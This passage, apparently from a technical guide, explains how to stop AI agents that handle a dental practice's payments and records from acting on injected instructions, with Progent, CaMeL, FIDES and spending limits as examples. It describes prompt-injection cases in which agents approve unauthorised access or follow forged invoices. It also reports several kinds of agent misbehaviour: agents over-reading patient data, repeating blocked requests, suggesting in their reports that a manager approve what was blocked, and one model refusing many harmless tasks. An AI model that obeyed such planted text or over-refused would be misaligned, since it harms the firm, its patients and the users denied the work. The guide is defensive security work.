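A correct rule can still fail when software passes it on in a simpler form. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that lets the agent send mail without restricting the content or recipient. The mail service checks the credential properly but would still deliver anything to anyone.

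Every effect that the credentials and checks make possible must be among the effects that the approved rule permits. If the rule permits only a payment of €420 to the lab for invoice 1042, a token for "payments:send" fails this requirement because it also makes it possible to pay €421 or to pay a stranger. A system that blocked all payments would meet the requirement, so meeting it doesn't show that the agent can still do its job.

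To pass the test and still pay the lab, either the bank or software between the agent and the bank has to check the amount, payee and invoice number. The practice cannot change its bank's software, but it can choose the software in between. Sharma and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for services that do not adopt PAuth, in which a trusted intermediary would hold the OAuth token, compare each call with the task, and forward only the calls that match or that the user has approved.

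## Checking every call outside the model

An *enforcement point* is code outside the model that allows, blocks or escalates a tool call before it takes effect. An instruction in a prompt cannot do this, because the model that processes the instruction also generates the payment call. If the practice relied on the agent's standing instructions to restrict payments to listed payees and at most €1,000 each, the model would receive that rule along with the invoices and bank transactions. It would usually follow the rule, but nothing would stop a payment that broke it.

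Training can teach models to rank a user's instructions above text in a document. Surapani and colleagues regard this training as a useful first filter, because the model then proposes fewer bad calls. But training only makes compliance more likely, and it leaves no record of the decision to inspect later.

### The same rule in the prompt and at the service

In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested one rule in both places. A browser agent worked in a user's signed-in session on a test website. In one scenario the user wanted a summary of a page, and in the other, help with unfinished setup tasks. Each page contained a two-sentence note from an outsider that presented an extra step as part of the work. The step was either to approve an outside application's access to the user's account or to register a web address that would receive the account's billing events. The user had named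 neither the application nor the address.

Without a defence, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the extra step in all 73 runs. In the 92 runs that used a harmless note instead, the agents never attempted it.

Hossen first instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise access and that text on web pages could not, but seven of ten unauthorised approvals still went through. Hossen then moved the rule to the service. Before the agent started, the service received a list of exactly what the task authorised, and it rejected everything else. The agents still sent the forbidden request in all 70 runs, but none succeeded. In another 73 runs, the user's task named the action, and the service allowed it every time.

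The 70 runs cover both models and both scenarios, while the instruction was tested on only one model in one scenario. In that scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 10 of 10 attacks with no defence, 7 of 10 with the instruction and none of 10 with the check. Ten runs is a small sample, and the result depended on the pages. When the pages' addresses and code labelled the parties' roles, only one attack in ten succeeded with the same instruction. A firm that tests its prompt on labelled pages could therefore think the prompt is much safer than it is.

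The check also has to compare exact values. When the task named one account and the page specified another, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the page's account in all five runs. The service rejected the submission each time, but a check on the application's name alone would have let it through. GPT-5.5 did not make this mistake in eight runs.

Hossen's service always started with a correct list, written by hand or by a simple program that recognised two forms of sentence. The experiment therefore measures enforcement, but not how often software would misread an ordinary instruction.

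A blocked attack can still do harm through the agent's report. In 49 of the 53 blocked runs in the access scenario, the agent's final answer listed approving the access as a next step for the reader. A manager who followed that advice would manually approve the access that the software had just blocked. The enforcement point should therefore notify the manager directly when it refuses a call.

Rules in prompts also fail when nobody is attacking. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, gave a mid-sized open model an airline's written policy and had it serve simulated customers. Of the calls that changed a booking or another record, 66.3% broke the policy under a strict test of whether the customer had confirmed each change, and 36.8% did under a more lenient test. Enforcing the rules outside the model cut violations to 2.6% under either test, and the agent completed at least as many tasks as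 before.

### How Progent checks a payment

Progent, the rule-based system mentioned earlier, sits between an agent and its tools. As Shi, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Progent*, each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the values in the call. In slightly simplified notation, the practice's payment rule could be:

```
allow send_payment
when { account in [lab_account, glove_supplier_account]
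       and 0 < amount and amount <= 1000 }
```

The rule lists account numbers instead of names because a false invoice can carry the lab's name. For every call, Progent does the following:

1. It picks out the rules for the tool in question.
2. It puts the rules that forbid calls ahead of those that allow them.
3. It applies the first rule whose conditions the call meets.
4. If the call meets none of them, it blocks the call.

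The last step is *default deny*: whatever nobody has allowed stays blocked.

| Call | Result under the rule above |
|---|---|
| Pay €420 to the lab's account | Allowed |
| Pay €420 to an account number copied from an invoice | Blocked, because the account is not on the list |
| Pay €1,150 to the lab's account | Blocked, because the amount is over €1,000 |
| Add a payee | Blocked, because no rule allows that tool |

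If the practice allowed every tool it had not forbidden, someone would have to foresee every dangerous one, including any the bank adds later.

A rule can also specify a *fallback*, which is what happens when the rule blocks a call. Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can continue. The practice wants the manager to decide about the €1,150 invoice, so it needs a second rule that forbids payments above €1,000 to listed accounts, with "ask the user" as the fallback.

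The error message is Progent's default, but it would be a poor choice here. It explains why the call failed and suggests trying other tools or arguments. The agent could then split the invoice into two payments of €575, and the rule would allow both.

Firms can stack policies in order of priority, with the owner's rules above the manager's and the manager's above those for a single task. Progent checks a lower layer only if the layers above neither allow nor forbid the call. A task's rules therefore can't undo the owner's ban on adding payees. But they can't undo an explicit permission from the owner either, so if the owner's layer allowed payments, the agent could pay suppliers even during a task that only required reading. The owner's layer should therefore contain mostly prohibitions, and permission to pay should be set in the rules for each task that needs it.

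### When a model writes and changes the rules

Few managers will write rules like this for every job, so Progent has a language model write a policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the model reads any invoices or web pages.

Some of what the agent needs becomes clear only later, so Progent can also update the policy after a tool call. A model first decides whether the call could justify an update, without access to the result. If it could, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. The result might contain an attacker's text, so a *solver*, a program that tests logical conditions, then compares the two policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if

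*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

The solver looks for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If it finds one, the update needs approval. Cutting the lab's limit from €1,000 to exactly €420 would go through automatically, while adding a new account number would need approval. A deceived model can therefore propose looser rules, but they take effect only with approval.

This protection depends on who approves expansions. The firm can set Progent to reject every expansion, refer expansions to a person or accept them all. Shi and colleagues used the last setting in their main tests to represent a careless user. With GPT-4o as the model, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Yu and colleagues report that task completion also fell, from 79.4% to 76.3%. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

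Because that setting accepts every update, the solver could not have stopped anything in those tests. The 1.0% reflects how well the model wrote policies and is little evidence about the guarantee. Most of the benefit came from the first policy, which cut attack success to 2.5% with updates switched off. Attack success fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never approve a malicious payee. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the reviewer would not have to respond constantly.

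Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at the update step, again with automatic approval, which raised attack success only slightly. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with a small open model, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Progent still cut attack success roughly sixfold, and an attack tailored to Progent did no better than an ordinary one. But they used a single handwritten attack, and warn that a stronger, automatically optimised one could do better.

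Yu and colleagues got a less favourable result when they ran Progent's automatic version on AgentDojo's banking tasks with their own open model. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of tasks completed without an attack also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. There were only 16 tasks, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

Of the sixteen attacks that got through, twelve involved two requests to pay a bill and four involved refunds. None of these requests named the recipient's account, so a policy written from them has no account number to check against. The manager's instruction to pay "the lab invoices" also omits the account, but the practice's payee list supplies it.

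Yu and colleagues' own system, NOMOS, takes its rules from the firm's standing policy instead of the individual request. On the banking tasks, its rule allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or accounts in the transaction history, and no attack succeeded. The rule also blocked payment of a genuine bill from a new supplier account. At the practice, transaction history would be a weaker safeguard than the payee list because, if incoming payments counted, a stranger could get into the history by sending two cents.

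### Where the check should sit

A payment request passes through several programs on its way to the bank, and any of them could check it. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions for the check, which reduce to four for a small firm.

| Position | Information available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model, in the program that runs the agent | The manager's instruction and everything the agent has read | A call may take a route that avoids it |
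| In a wrapper around the payment tool | The amount and account in each payment | It has no record of what the manager wanted |
| At a gateway that all tool calls pass through | Every call, its access token and the practice's own lists | Other software must forward the instruction |
| At the bank or records service | Every request that reaches the account or records | It often has only the credential to go on |

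A check near the model has more information about the task but less power to refuse a call. The bank can check and stop every payment from the account, but it often has the least information about why the agent is paying.

Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant asked to summarise a week's meetings. Text in one invitation leads it to try to email salary details to an outsider. A wrapper around the email tool can detect the outside recipient but cannot detect whether the user requested the email. A gateway that receives only the token must either block all outside email or let this one through. The program running the agent has enough information to determine that the user did not request the email and to block it for that reason, but only a check at the email service will catch a message sent by a route that bypasses the program.

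Agents can often call tools by routes that bypass an outside check. Progent can run as a separate proxy, so a firm doesn't have to change its agent's code, but the proxy cannot check calls to tools built into the agent. Developers can check those calls by adding Progent to the agent's code.

Another way to avoid the trade-off is to send the task's details to the service, as Hossen's test site did and as PAuth does with the signed task. A real bank would need to recognise when an agent was using the session. It would also need to receive the list of authorised actions through a channel that no web page or invoice could write to.

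Until banks offer this, the practice's best option is probably the intermediary that Sharma and colleagues suggest. This is a gateway that holds the only credential for making payments, so the agent cannot bypass it. The gateway can also receive the manager's instruction directly from the program where the manager types it. A lower limit set at the bank would still help if the gateway failed.

A gateway can also look up facts that the agent never sees. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies calls that break a rule because of facts that appear in nothing the agent has read. For example, the owner might have marked the €610 invoice as disputed in the accounts, while the invoice, the order and the bank transactions all look normal. Even a model that followed every rule it was given would pay the invoice, but the gateway could check the accounts and refuse the payment.

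### Rules that cover more than one call

Progent's conditions apply to the values in one call, so they can't add up a week's payments or detect that the agent has already paid an invoice or split a payment in two. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of rule by what a checker has to examine.

| What the checker examines | Example at the practice |
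|---|---|
| The current call | No payment may exceed €1,000 |
| Earlier calls and their results | The agent must have found a matching order |
| How long ago something happened | The match must be less than a day old |
| The meaning of free text | An email must not reveal a patient's treatment |

Ordinary software can enforce the first three if it has a reliable record of the session. The fourth needs a person or a model to interpret the text.

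*Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language for whole sequences. Software allows a call only if everything the agent has done so far, plus that call, could be the beginning of a permitted sequence. The language can also carry a value from one step to a later one. For each lab invoice, the practice could permit this sequence:

1. Read the invoice and record its number and total.
2. Find the order and require the same total.
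3. Search the bank transactions and require that nobody has paid this invoice.
4. Pay exactly that total to the lab, once.

A second payment for the same invoice would not fit the sequence. Two payments of €575 would not fit either, because neither equals the invoice total. The agent could still work on three invoices at once, since the language allows sequences to overlap. The language also allows conditions written in plain language, but a model has to judge those, so the practice would do better to keep them out of the payment step.

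*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a much blunter sequence rule that can block a sensitive tool once an untrusted source has influenced the agent, however many steps come in between. This would suit a tool that emails outsiders, but it would also stop the lab job. Information-flow labels can be more selective because they follow individual pieces of data.

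*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a system that records which messages, tool results and approvals influenced each action. A rule can therefore require that a particular approval led to a particular payment. Yu and colleagues report that FORGE raised the number of successful trials from 52 to 88 out of 90 on six selected airline and retail tasks.

The history must not depend on what the agent reports. An agent that misread an order may report that the totals match, and a checker that accepted that report would approve the payment. Yu and colleagues' system therefore builds the history only from tool results and what the user typed.

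### When the check breaks down

If the checker crashes or takes too long, the software that sends payments should treat the lack of an answer as a refusal. Otherwise an attacker could get a payment through by overloading the checker, and an ordinary fault would remove every limit. A refusal usually just delays the payment, which the manager can make by hand. The same default makes sense for full patient records, though the practice could reasonably let the agent keep looking up order numbers.

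Simple checks are less likely to time out. NOMOS takes microseconds per decision because it compares values without calling a model. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a rival design in which a model reads the whole conversation before each important call, the average simulation took 74% longer.

If the bank's confirmation gets lost, the gateway should look up the payment at the bank by its invoice number before trying again, so that it doesn't pay twice.

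The checker must also keep refusing when an agent repeats a forbidden request. In Hossen's 70 blocked runs, the agents sent 103 forbidden requests, and the service rejected them all. A checker that allowed a request after three refusals, or kept asking the manager to approve it until the manager said yes, would have offered much less protection.

A checker can work correctly and still enforce a bad rule. When Yu and colleagues had a model turn written policies into rules, their software repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones because they could not work as written. One rule required the agent to verify a customer's identity before using any tool, which blocked the two tools that verify identity. Denying calls by default makes such mistakes safe, but it can stop the agent from working.

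Some faults in rules show up only in use. Yu and colleagues replayed their rules against records of earlier sessions and found one that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it covered in successful tasks. The practice could likewise test a new rule on last month's payments before switching it on. If the rule would have blocked the electricity bill, somebody can correct the rule before the next bill is due.

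## Reading records and what it does to payment authority

A check on each payment comes too late to control what the agent has already read. At the dental practice, patient data the agent reads can leak through a reply, an email or the values in a tool call. Text in a record can also steer a later payment, as when an invoice contains a thief's account number. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend separately tracking who gave authority to whom and where each piece of information came from. For example, the manager may have properly authorised a payment whose amount came from a stranger.

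### Limits on what the agent can read

The practice can limit reading in five ways.

| Limit | Setting for the lab job |
|---|---|
| Rows | This lab's invoices and orders, and outgoing bank payments |
| Fields | Numbers, dates, totals and payee accounts |
| Purpose | Only during a task that pays suppliers |
| Time | Bank payments from the last 90 days |
| Volume | At most 100 records per task |

Letting the agent read only outgoing payments helps against both dangers. It needs no other payment records to check whether the practice has already paid an invoice. Excluding incoming payments hides what patients have paid and the description fields that strangers can write in. The volume limit is cruder because it doesn't distinguish necessary records from unnecessary ones, but it would stop a misled agent from copying the whole patient list.

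Field limits need more thought, because even a lab invoice can contain clinical details.

| Record | Fields the lab job needs | Fields to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Lab invoice | Invoice number, order number, total, due date | Patient's name, tooth number, shade of the crown |
| Practice's order | Order number, lab, agreed price, whether the work has arrived, whether anyone has paid | Patient's name, dentist's instructions |
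| Outgoing payment | Date, amount, payee account, invoice number | Everything else |
| Patient file | None | Bills, diagnoses, X-rays, medication, medical history |

An agent that answers a patient's billing question needs that patient's treatment dates, charges, payments and balance. It may need the name of a procedure to explain a charge, but it doesn't need the X-ray that led the dentist to recommend the procedure.

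Health software already has a standard for some of these limits. FHIR is a common format for exchanging health records, and SMART on FHIR adds OAuth scopes to it. In version 2 of those scopes, a practice could grant this permission:

```
user/Invoice.rs?status=issued
```

The letters "r" and "s" allow the program to read and search, and the last part restricts it to invoices the practice has issued. The scope can limit rows in this way but not fields, so a program that may read an invoice may also read any notes on it. FHIR does let a program request selected fields, but the program chooses them and can request more next time. To limit fields, the practice would have to add its own filter between the agent and the records.

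Privacy law has the same general aim. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, a principle called *data minimisation*. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA has a "minimum necessary" standard. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) explains that this standard exempts treatment, and that organisations generally apply it through staff roles instead of reviewing each request. Checking every read by an agent would therefore be stricter than HIPAA requires. It is still a sensible precaution, because an agent could open hundreds of files in a minute, which a receptionist with the same access rarely does.

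### Agents that read more than they need

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,182 invented tasks in 16 fields, including health and finance. Nobody attacked the agents, and each task offered a narrow way to get all the data the agent needed. In one task, the agent needed two laboratory results and could request either those two fields or the whole patient record, which included a national identity number and a home address. The share of tasks in which an agent took in unneeded data ranged from 6.8% for a small Llama model to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

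Models that completed more tasks generally read more than they needed to more often. A written instruction to respect privacy reduced this over-reading, but all five models that received it still did it at more than half their original rate. The rate fell from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Those models are now old, and some newer ones do much better. Lee and colleagues ran 374,000 trials with five models and synthetic patient records, and planted unique marker strings in the identifying data to track where it went. In tasks that needed only clinical facts and not the patient's identity, Claude Opus 4.8 never fetched identifiers. GPT-5.5 did so in 20.9% of trials under the weakest privacy policy but in none under the two strictest. The other three models still fetched identifiers unnecessarily in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials under the strictest policy.

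In 48% to 93% of those unnecessary fetches, the final answer contained no identifier. A manager who checked only the agent's replies would have missed these fetches, so the practice needs a log of every read. The extra data did not clearly make the answers more complete.

In many of the trials, the user pressured the agent, most effectively by claiming without evidence that somebody had already approved the access. Lee and colleagues then added a check before each read, which cut one model's rate of hidden, unnecessary reads from 3.7% to almost zero. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no mistakes, but this was inevitable because the researchers had labelled the tasks using the same criterion. Still, the practice usually knows the type of task in advance, so its software can block patient files when the agent is paying suppliers, without having a model judge each request.

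Strict limits can also keep an agent from reading data its task needs. Under the second-strictest policy, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the reads its tasks required.

An agent that has read unneeded data can disclose it through an ordinary tool call. *ToolMinimize* (2026) reports that agents put an average of 5.9 sensitive items into each call, about 3.7 of them unnecessary. Medical details turned up even in travel and financial queries. If the practice's agent has read that a patient is having chemotherapy, it might mention this in a message to the lab about a delayed crown.

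Firms often set permissions for a whole department's work instead of one case, which lets an agent read more records than it needs. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent in regulated finance that checked new customers' identities. The access system could not tie a credential to a single agent's task, so the agent's tools received broad service-account permissions. Nobody had misused them, but the access review contained no justification for the permissions beyond what the task required.

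### Harmless facts that add up

*Aggregation* is when several permitted reads together reveal something that none reveals alone. Suppose the lab's delivery list shows that a denture arrived for fitting on Tuesday, without the patient's name. The appointment book shows eleven patients that day, without their treatments. The bank transactions show that one of the eleven paid €1,400 on Wednesday. An agent with access to all three can make a good guess at who wears the denture.

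Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes one behaviour of this kind. In their example, an agent retrieves a shopper's individual purchases, which the task does not require, and infers that the shopper is pregnant. When the researchers questioned the agents after each task, cases of this behaviour had the highest average disclosure rate, at 53.3%.

An agent that can both read records and send data can also leak protected data, so some of the systems described earlier forbid certain pairs of actions. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) adds that whether protected data has leaked depends on the whole sequence of calls, including which data moved and where it went.

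Surapani and colleagues identify limits on aggregation as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. The practice can at least give the agent less information to combine. Software could compare orders with payments and give the agent only the result, such as "order 87 matches and is unpaid", instead of both lists. Using separate agents for supplier payments and patient questions would also help, provided they don't share a memory.

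### Following one invoice to the bank

The agent needs the invoice, which an outsider wrote, so limits on reading cannot remove it. An *information-flow label* on data records where the data came from and who may see it. The label stays attached when software copies the data, extracts part of it or combines it with something else.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts: whether the data is trusted, and the set of people who may read it. When software combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people allowed to read both may read it:

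(t₁, R₁) combined with (t₂, R₂) = (the lower of t₁ and t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

If the manager and the lab may read an invoice, and the manager and the receptionist may read the matching order, only the manager may read a summary of both. The rule does not solve the problem of aggregation, where records reveal more together than they do separately. A receptionist who may read the delivery list, the appointment book and the bank transactions may also read a summary of all three.

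Here is how the €420 invoice could travel from the inbox to the bank:

1. The lab's email arrives with a PDF attached. The practice's software labels the whole message untrusted, even though it comes from the lab's real address, because a thief may have broken into the lab's mailbox.
2. A model with no access to tools extracts the invoice number, order number, total and account number. All four values keep the untrusted label.
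3. Ordinary software uses the order number to find the practice's own order, which is trusted. The order is to the lab, for €420, and the crown has arrived.
4. The software confirms that the two totals agree and that nobody has paid for this order.
5. It takes the amount from the order and the account number from the payee list, and sends the payment.

The invoice determines which order the practice pays, but not the amount or the recipient. At worst, a forged invoice with a real order number could make the practice pay the lab early for work it has already received.

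A payment value taken from untrusted text must match an independent source or have a person's approval. The €10 courier charge on the €610 invoice appears only in untrusted text, so the manager has to decide whether to approve it. If the invoice also asked for payment to a new account, the software should tell the manager instead of just using the old one, because the request may be a sign of fraud.

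Matching an invoice to an order is an independent check only if the invoice's sender could not have written both. If the agent created the order from an email that appeared to come from the lab, comparing the two would not verify the invoice. Calling the phone number on the invoice to confirm a new account has the same problem.

### Lowering payment authority after an untrusted read

If the agent opens the PDF invoice itself, instead of leaving that to a model without tools, the invoice's text may influence any of its later actions. Software outside the model can't reliably tell which decisions were affected, so the practice can lower the agent's authority for the rest of the task.

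With the permission pairs used earlier, an agent that pays suppliers holds (1, 2): it can read selected fields and make payments within limits. After the agent reads untrusted text, its payment level becomes

the lower of its granted level and the ceiling for the least trusted text it has read.

If the ceiling is 2 for trusted records and 1 for untrusted text, the agent drops to (1, 1). It can still match invoices with orders and prepare drafts, but a person must release all three payments. Lowering the level when the agent reads untrusted text is safer than waiting for suspicious behaviour, because a well-written false invoice causes a payment that looks normal.

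Reading more records cannot restore the agent's higher level of payment authority, because opening a trusted order does not remove the invoice from the agent's context. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves this for its labelling system. In that system, an approval applies to one exact call and leaves the agent's label unchanged, so after the manager approves the €420 payment, the agent still cannot pay €610 on its own.

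The level can safely return to normal when a new task begins with an empty context. Resetting it while keeping the conversation would be a mistake. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* gives the example of a search result that contains an instruction for the agent to grant access to the user's location on the next request. If the system no longer tracks where that instruction came from but the model can still read it, the next task is compromised from the start.

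Some tools read and act in one step, so a permission check has to cover what the tool is about to read as well as what the agent has already read. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that opens a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A check based only on what the agent has already read would allow the call, because the agent has not yet seen the ledger.

The system can also read untrusted text without lowering the main agent's level. A temporary copy of the agent reads the text and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a short list, and the system then discards the copy. The fixed format stops instructions in the invoice from reaching the main agent, but a misled copy can still choose the wrong answer. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected test runs, and the agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, depending on the set-up.

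### CaMeL, FIDES and SEAgent

Three well-known systems attach labels to different things, which changes what would happen to the lab job.

| System | What has a label | Likely result for the €420 payment |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Each value | Goes through if the amount and account come from the practice's own records |
| FIDES | Each value and the conversation | Goes through if the main model never opens the invoice |
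| SEAgent | Each tool, agent and database | Blocked under the rules its developers tested |

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the manager's request but none of the invoices, and writes a short program for the whole job. A quarantined model reads the invoices and fills in values, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and applies rules to those labels before each tool call. An invoice can therefore change a value in the program but cannot add a step.

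A thief may only need to change a value that the agent reads. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* describes a homeowner who asked an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text containing a different ID to the message, and CaMeL followed its original plan but let the attacker in. A rule against taking IDs from messages would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the homeowner's genuine request.

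*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a payment rule of this kind, under which neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted text. It extends CaMeL by checking the privileged model's program before any tool runs. The practice would therefore discover a forbidden payment before the agent paid any invoices, rather than partway through paying them.

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets a single model plan step by step. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, or have a separate model without tools extract information from it. If the planning model opens the variable, FIDES treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks any later payment.

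A firm can also let FIDES accept a yes-or-no answer from the separate model, since one word is too short to contain an instruction. This works well for a question like "Is there an invoice attached?" but would be dangerous for "Has the manager approved this?", because the attacker would need only one false "yes".

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks used in several of the earlier tests, with GPT-4o as the model.

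| System | Successful attacks in all four settings | Harmless banking tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 98.8% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.5% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 65.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 52.5% |

The checks stopped every attack, whichever agent they protected. Hiding text in variables mainly helped agents finish more tasks under the checks, raising the share of banking tasks completed from 37.5% to 52.5%.

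SEAgent, the system proposed in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, labels tools rather than individual values. Each label covers what the tool acts on, how sensitive the action is and whether its results are trustworthy. SEAgent also keeps a map of how information has moved between tools and agents. Its rules include the blunt one described earlier, which blocks sensitive tools after untrusted input. On AgentDojo, these rules cut attack success from 39.1% to zero. If no rule applies, SEAgent allows the call, whereas Progent blocks it.

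The developers measured false alarms on a different benchmark, API-Bank, and found only two, both after an agent had consulted Wikipedia. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use, which would remove the alarms, but strangers can edit Wikipedia. The low number of false alarms is also weak evidence about the lab job, which the rules would block.

### Which of the 2025 results still hold

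The attack figures for unprotected agents are out of date. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. These were standard attacks, so GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to others. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

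Across the five models, giving each agent its own CaMeL protection reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. All the remaining attacks crossed from one agent to another. For example, one agent copied text from a web page into its instructions to a second agent. The text arrived without its label, so the second agent treated the instructions as its user's. Sending outside text through a separate channel, with its label attached, stopped every attack.

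The practice could make the same mistake if one agent read invoices and sent a payment agent "Pay this:" followed by the invoice text. The payment agent should instead receive an order number in a separate field and look up the order itself.

The loss of usefulness has also shrunk but not disappeared. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models are better at writing a program for data they cannot see. But Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's label rules for these tests, so the figures don't include any usefulness lost by forbidding payments based on untrusted text.

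A better model does not remove that drawback. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES is designed to block these tasks. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran the 16 harmless banking tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, both CaMeL and their own system blocked six of them. A more capable model might find a permitted way to complete some tasks, but if the amount appears only in the file, a person has to approve it.

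### Labels that spread too far

Labels tend to accumulate because a model's output may depend on anything in its context, so cautious software gives the output every label in that context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result "label explosion", in which all the data eventually has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. If the practice's agent reads a patient's bill on Monday morning and keeps it in context, a list of glove prices it writes that afternoon will also be labeled confidential.

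One remedy is to estimate which inputs affected an output and drop the other labels. On AgentDojo, *Sightline* (2026) removed more of the unnecessary labels than any of seven other methods, the best of which removed 38.3%. It kept the labels on almost all the data involved in attacks, and no attack succeeded. Missing a few labels may be acceptable when deciding who can see a list of glove prices, but for payments, the practice would do better to keep the strict rule and take the amount from its own order.

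*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that confining sensitive tools to particular agents can reduce how much useful work labels block. For example, if one agent only answers patients' questions and another pays suppliers, the first can become untrusted without delaying payments.

Somebody also has to assign the labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a firm does not know in advance which attacks it will face. The practice could instead treat every field that an outsider can write in as untrusted. This rule is easy to apply to invoices and incoming payments, but harder to apply to a calendar entry, whose description can be trusted only if the manager wrote it rather than a visitor.

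The manager may not be able to change the labels either. Michael and Roesner found that systems of this kind often let users label their own requests but not outside data or tools. They also note that CaMeL and FIDES fix their security policies by design, so two firms with different needs would get the same rules.

Free text can also make a field's privacy label wrong. A receptionist might type "card declined, try again after her chemotherapy" in the notes on a bill. The field is labelled as billing data, but the note reveals a patient's illness. A model could scan for such remarks but would miss some. For most tasks, the practice can avoid the problem by withholding the notes field from the agent, and let it open a note only when a patient's question depends on it.

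## Spending limits and signed payment mandates

Labels and matching rules may still let a false invoice through. A bank or card issuer can limit the loss without reading any invoices, because it only has to add up amounts and compare account numbers.

### The most an agent can spend in a week

A payment provider can set five limits: a cap on each payment, a maximum number of payments in a period, a budget for that period, a list of payees and an expiry date. Suppose the practice keeps its €1,000 cap and its weekly budget of €2,500, and adds a limit of five payments a week. If the cap is p, the number of payments N and the budget B, the most the agent can pay out in one period without anyone's approval is

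min(N × p, B).

In this example, the maximum is min(5 × €1,000, €2,500) = €2,500. The limit of five payments doesn't lower the maximum, because the budget runs out first. A limit of two payments would lower it to €2,000, but the agent could then pay only two bills a week. Limiting the number of payments is more useful against repeated small payments, such as the $3 licence fee on the fake documentation page.

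The payee list determines who can receive the money but doesn't change the maximum. The expiry date determines how many weekly budgets the agent can spend. If the permission lasts 12 weeks and nobody checks the account, the agent could pay out 12 × €2,500 = €30,000.

The three lab invoices fit within the weekly limits, but one exceeds the cap.

| Invoice | Within the €1,000 cap? | Weekly total after payment | Payments used | Provider's response |
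|---|---|---|---|---|
| €420 | Yes | €420 | 1 of 5 | Pays |
| €610 | Yes | €1,030 | 2 of 5 | Pays |
| €1,150 | No | €2,180 | 3 of 5 | Waits for a person's approval |

The provider would pay the €610 invoice without asking about the €10 courier charge, since it has no copy of the order.

The provider could also refuse the €1,150 lab invoice after the manager approves it, if the agent makes other payments in the meantime. If the agent pays a €400 glove bill on Tuesday, the week's total rises to €1,430. Paying the lab invoice on Thursday would take it to €2,580, which is over the weekly limit. To avoid this, the provider can set aside €1,150 when the request goes to the manager and release it if the manager says no. With that money set aside, the agent would have €320 left for the rest of the week.

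### Week boundaries and parallel agents

The formula covers only one period, but the agent can spend two periods' budgets close together. If a weekly budget of €2,500 resets when Monday begins, the agent could pay out €2,500 late on Sunday and another €2,500 a few minutes later, spending €5,000 in one night without breaking the weekly limit.

The open-banking company Yapily, for example, resets its calendar-based weekly limits every Monday at midnight Coordinated Universal Time, according to its *Mandate details*. That is one or two in the morning in Berlin, when nobody at a dental practice is watching the account.

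A *rolling window* prevents the doubling. Before each payment, the provider adds up everything the agent has paid in the past seven days and refuses the payment if it would bring the total above €2,500. An agent that spends the whole budget on Sunday evening has to wait until the following Sunday evening to pay again. The provider has to store the time of every payment instead of a single running total, which is a small burden for halving the maximum.

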